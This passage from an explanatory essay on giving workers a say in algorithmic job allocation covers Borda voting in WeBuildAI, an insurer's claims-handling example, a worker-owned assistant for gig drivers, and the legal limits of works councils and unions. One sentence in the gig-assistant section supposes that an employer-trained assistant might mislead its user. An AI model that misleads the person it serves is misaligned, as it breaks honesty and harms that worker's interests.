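1 + *h* > 2 − 2*h*, which gives *h* > 1/3

The handlers need only a third of the vote because Nadia is an acceptable second choice for everyone else. They would need more than half if each model could vote only for its favourite. A Borda count therefore tends to favour compromises, which suits a team that has to keep working together.

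The same calculation shows how an employer could keep control while appearing to share it. If the insurer gives the handlers 30% of the vote, Ines will still get the call even if every handler builds a careful model. When the Pittsburgh participants gave their views on how to divide the votes, they gave the non-profit's staff the largest share on average, nearly half. Workers might accept a similar division, but only if they have a real chance to reject it.

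In an office, the method would also face problems that hardly arose in Pittsburgh. Food donors don't depend on the non-profit for a salary, so they have little reason to hide or exaggerate their views. A handler might exaggerate her dislike of fire calls to avoid them. A model of what Ines thinks is fair is also a detailed profile of her, so it would be better for an independent body to hold it than the insurer.

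### An assistant that belongs to the worker

Works councils and WeBuildAI both need some cooperation from the organisation that runs the system. *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative that needs none, in which each platform worker owns and programs an assistant. The researchers have not yet tested it as a working system.

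The assistant would run on the same phone as the platform's app. The worker first tells it her goals and limits, which requires no programming skill. One driver the researchers consulted was caring for somebody at home and wanted to stay close enough to return quickly. Another might own a hybrid car, which uses less fuel on local streets than on motorways, so the route that is cheapest for most drivers would be wrong for her.

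When the platform offers a job, the assistant reads the distance, time and pay from the screen and shares them with the assistants of other workers in the network. Workers may also share their locations. Models trained on the pooled data estimate where demand will rise and which offers are worth taking. The assistant advises the worker according to her own goals and explains its reasons, but she makes the decision.

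Sharing data in this way could help drivers check suspicions that none of them could test alone. Some told the researchers that the platform seemed to stop sending them jobs when they were close to earning a bonus. One driver's quiet hour isn't enough to confirm this, but records from several hundred drivers could show whether offers became rarer just before the bonus. The assistant would also have less incentive to mislead its user than one that an employer trains to raise the team's total, because it would be judged by how well it served the user's own goal.

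The researchers based the idea partly on six interviews with drivers and two sessions with labour organisers in Chicago, so it is unclear how many workers would want it. The platform can also limit the assistant's influence. It can lower a driver's acceptance rate when she follows the assistant's recommendation to decline an offer, hide the destination until she accepts, or change its app so that the assistant can no longer read the screen.

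Better advice may also stop working once everyone has it. If 10 extra fares are waiting at the airport and 40 drivers go there on their assistants' advice, 30 of them make the trip for nothing. The network would need a rule for sharing out the fares, and its members would then have to decide on a group objective of their own.

The idea is harder for an office worker like Ines to use, because reading customers' claims with private software would probably break her employer's security rules and data protection law. If her employer agreed, a union could run a shared version for her team that used handling times but no customer data. The handlers could then at least check whether the same few people were getting the fire calls.

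### Who gets left out

An employer can consult widely and still hear mostly from managers, who attend the vendor's demonstrations, know the budget and have time for meetings. If nobody has complained to him, a claims manager may sincerely report that the team likes the new system. Elected representatives reduce this problem, but a council of long-serving day staff may know little about the night shift. The insurer and the council could run a trial with handlers from every shift and hear their views without their supervisor in the room. Asking each handler to choose between two allocations at a time, as in WeBuildAI, would also reach people who never speak at meetings.

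Giving every worker a vote doesn't protect those who are outvoted. Suppose 55 of the sixty handlers vote to send all fire calls to the five calmest. Each of the 55 escapes an unpleasant task, and the five get a job that may make them ill. A vote counts how many people prefer the plan, not how much each person would lose. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), a union of white locomotive firemen had used its bargaining power to push Black firemen out of their jobs. The US Supreme Court held that a union with the exclusive right to represent workers must represent all of them fairly.

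Some protections therefore have to be ones that a simple majority can't remove. A minimum level of satisfaction for each worker is one, if the agreement requires more than a simple majority to remove it, and data protection law is another. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that a works agreement can't authorise data processing that the GDPR forbids. The case concerned a German company that had transferred employee data, including data its works agreement didn't cover, to its parent company to test personnel software. The Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee who had sued €200, which suggests that workers can receive little compensation even when a collective agreement can't override their rights.

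Employers also object that bargaining is slow, and they have a point. In the insurer's example, a six-month delay costs €45,000, half a year's combined gain from the original design. The redesign adds €15,000 a year, so the team would have to use it for three years to make up for the delay, and the insurer may have replaced the software by then. A works council that insists on negotiating every monthly update could easily do more harm than good. It can avoid most of the delay by agreeing on limits once, such as which data the system may use and how far the weights can move, and reopening talks only when the insurer wants to exceed them. Starting talks while the insurer is still comparing products, before it signs a contract, would also help.

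Most of these arrangements don't help people without representatives. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, but the larger ones usually do, so councils cover roughly two-fifths of private-sector employees. About one in ten American workers belongs to a union. A non-union American company can't simply set up its own version of a works council, because federal law bars employers from dominating a body that negotiates over working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board applied this rule in 1992 to committees that the manufacturer Electromation had created to discuss matters such as pay and attendance.

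Workers without a union can still act together, as Meta's engineers did with their petition, and American law protects many who do. But they have to organise again for each new system, and the employer can wait for their attention to fade. Rights that apply without a union, such as a right to see the weights and to have a human reconsider a decision, are more reliable for them. The Platform Work Directive takes this approach by requiring platforms without workers' representatives to inform workers directly about planned changes.

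Customers may have no representative in any of these negotiations. The insurer and its handlers could agree on a comfortable pace that leaves families waiting on the phone. Competition and insurance regulators limit this somewhat, but a family whose house has just burned down can't easily switch insurers. WeBuildAI handles this better than ordinary bargaining because the organisations that received the food had their own models and votes. An insurer could similarly invite former claimants to help decide how to weigh a faster answer against sparing a handler a fifth fire call in one day.
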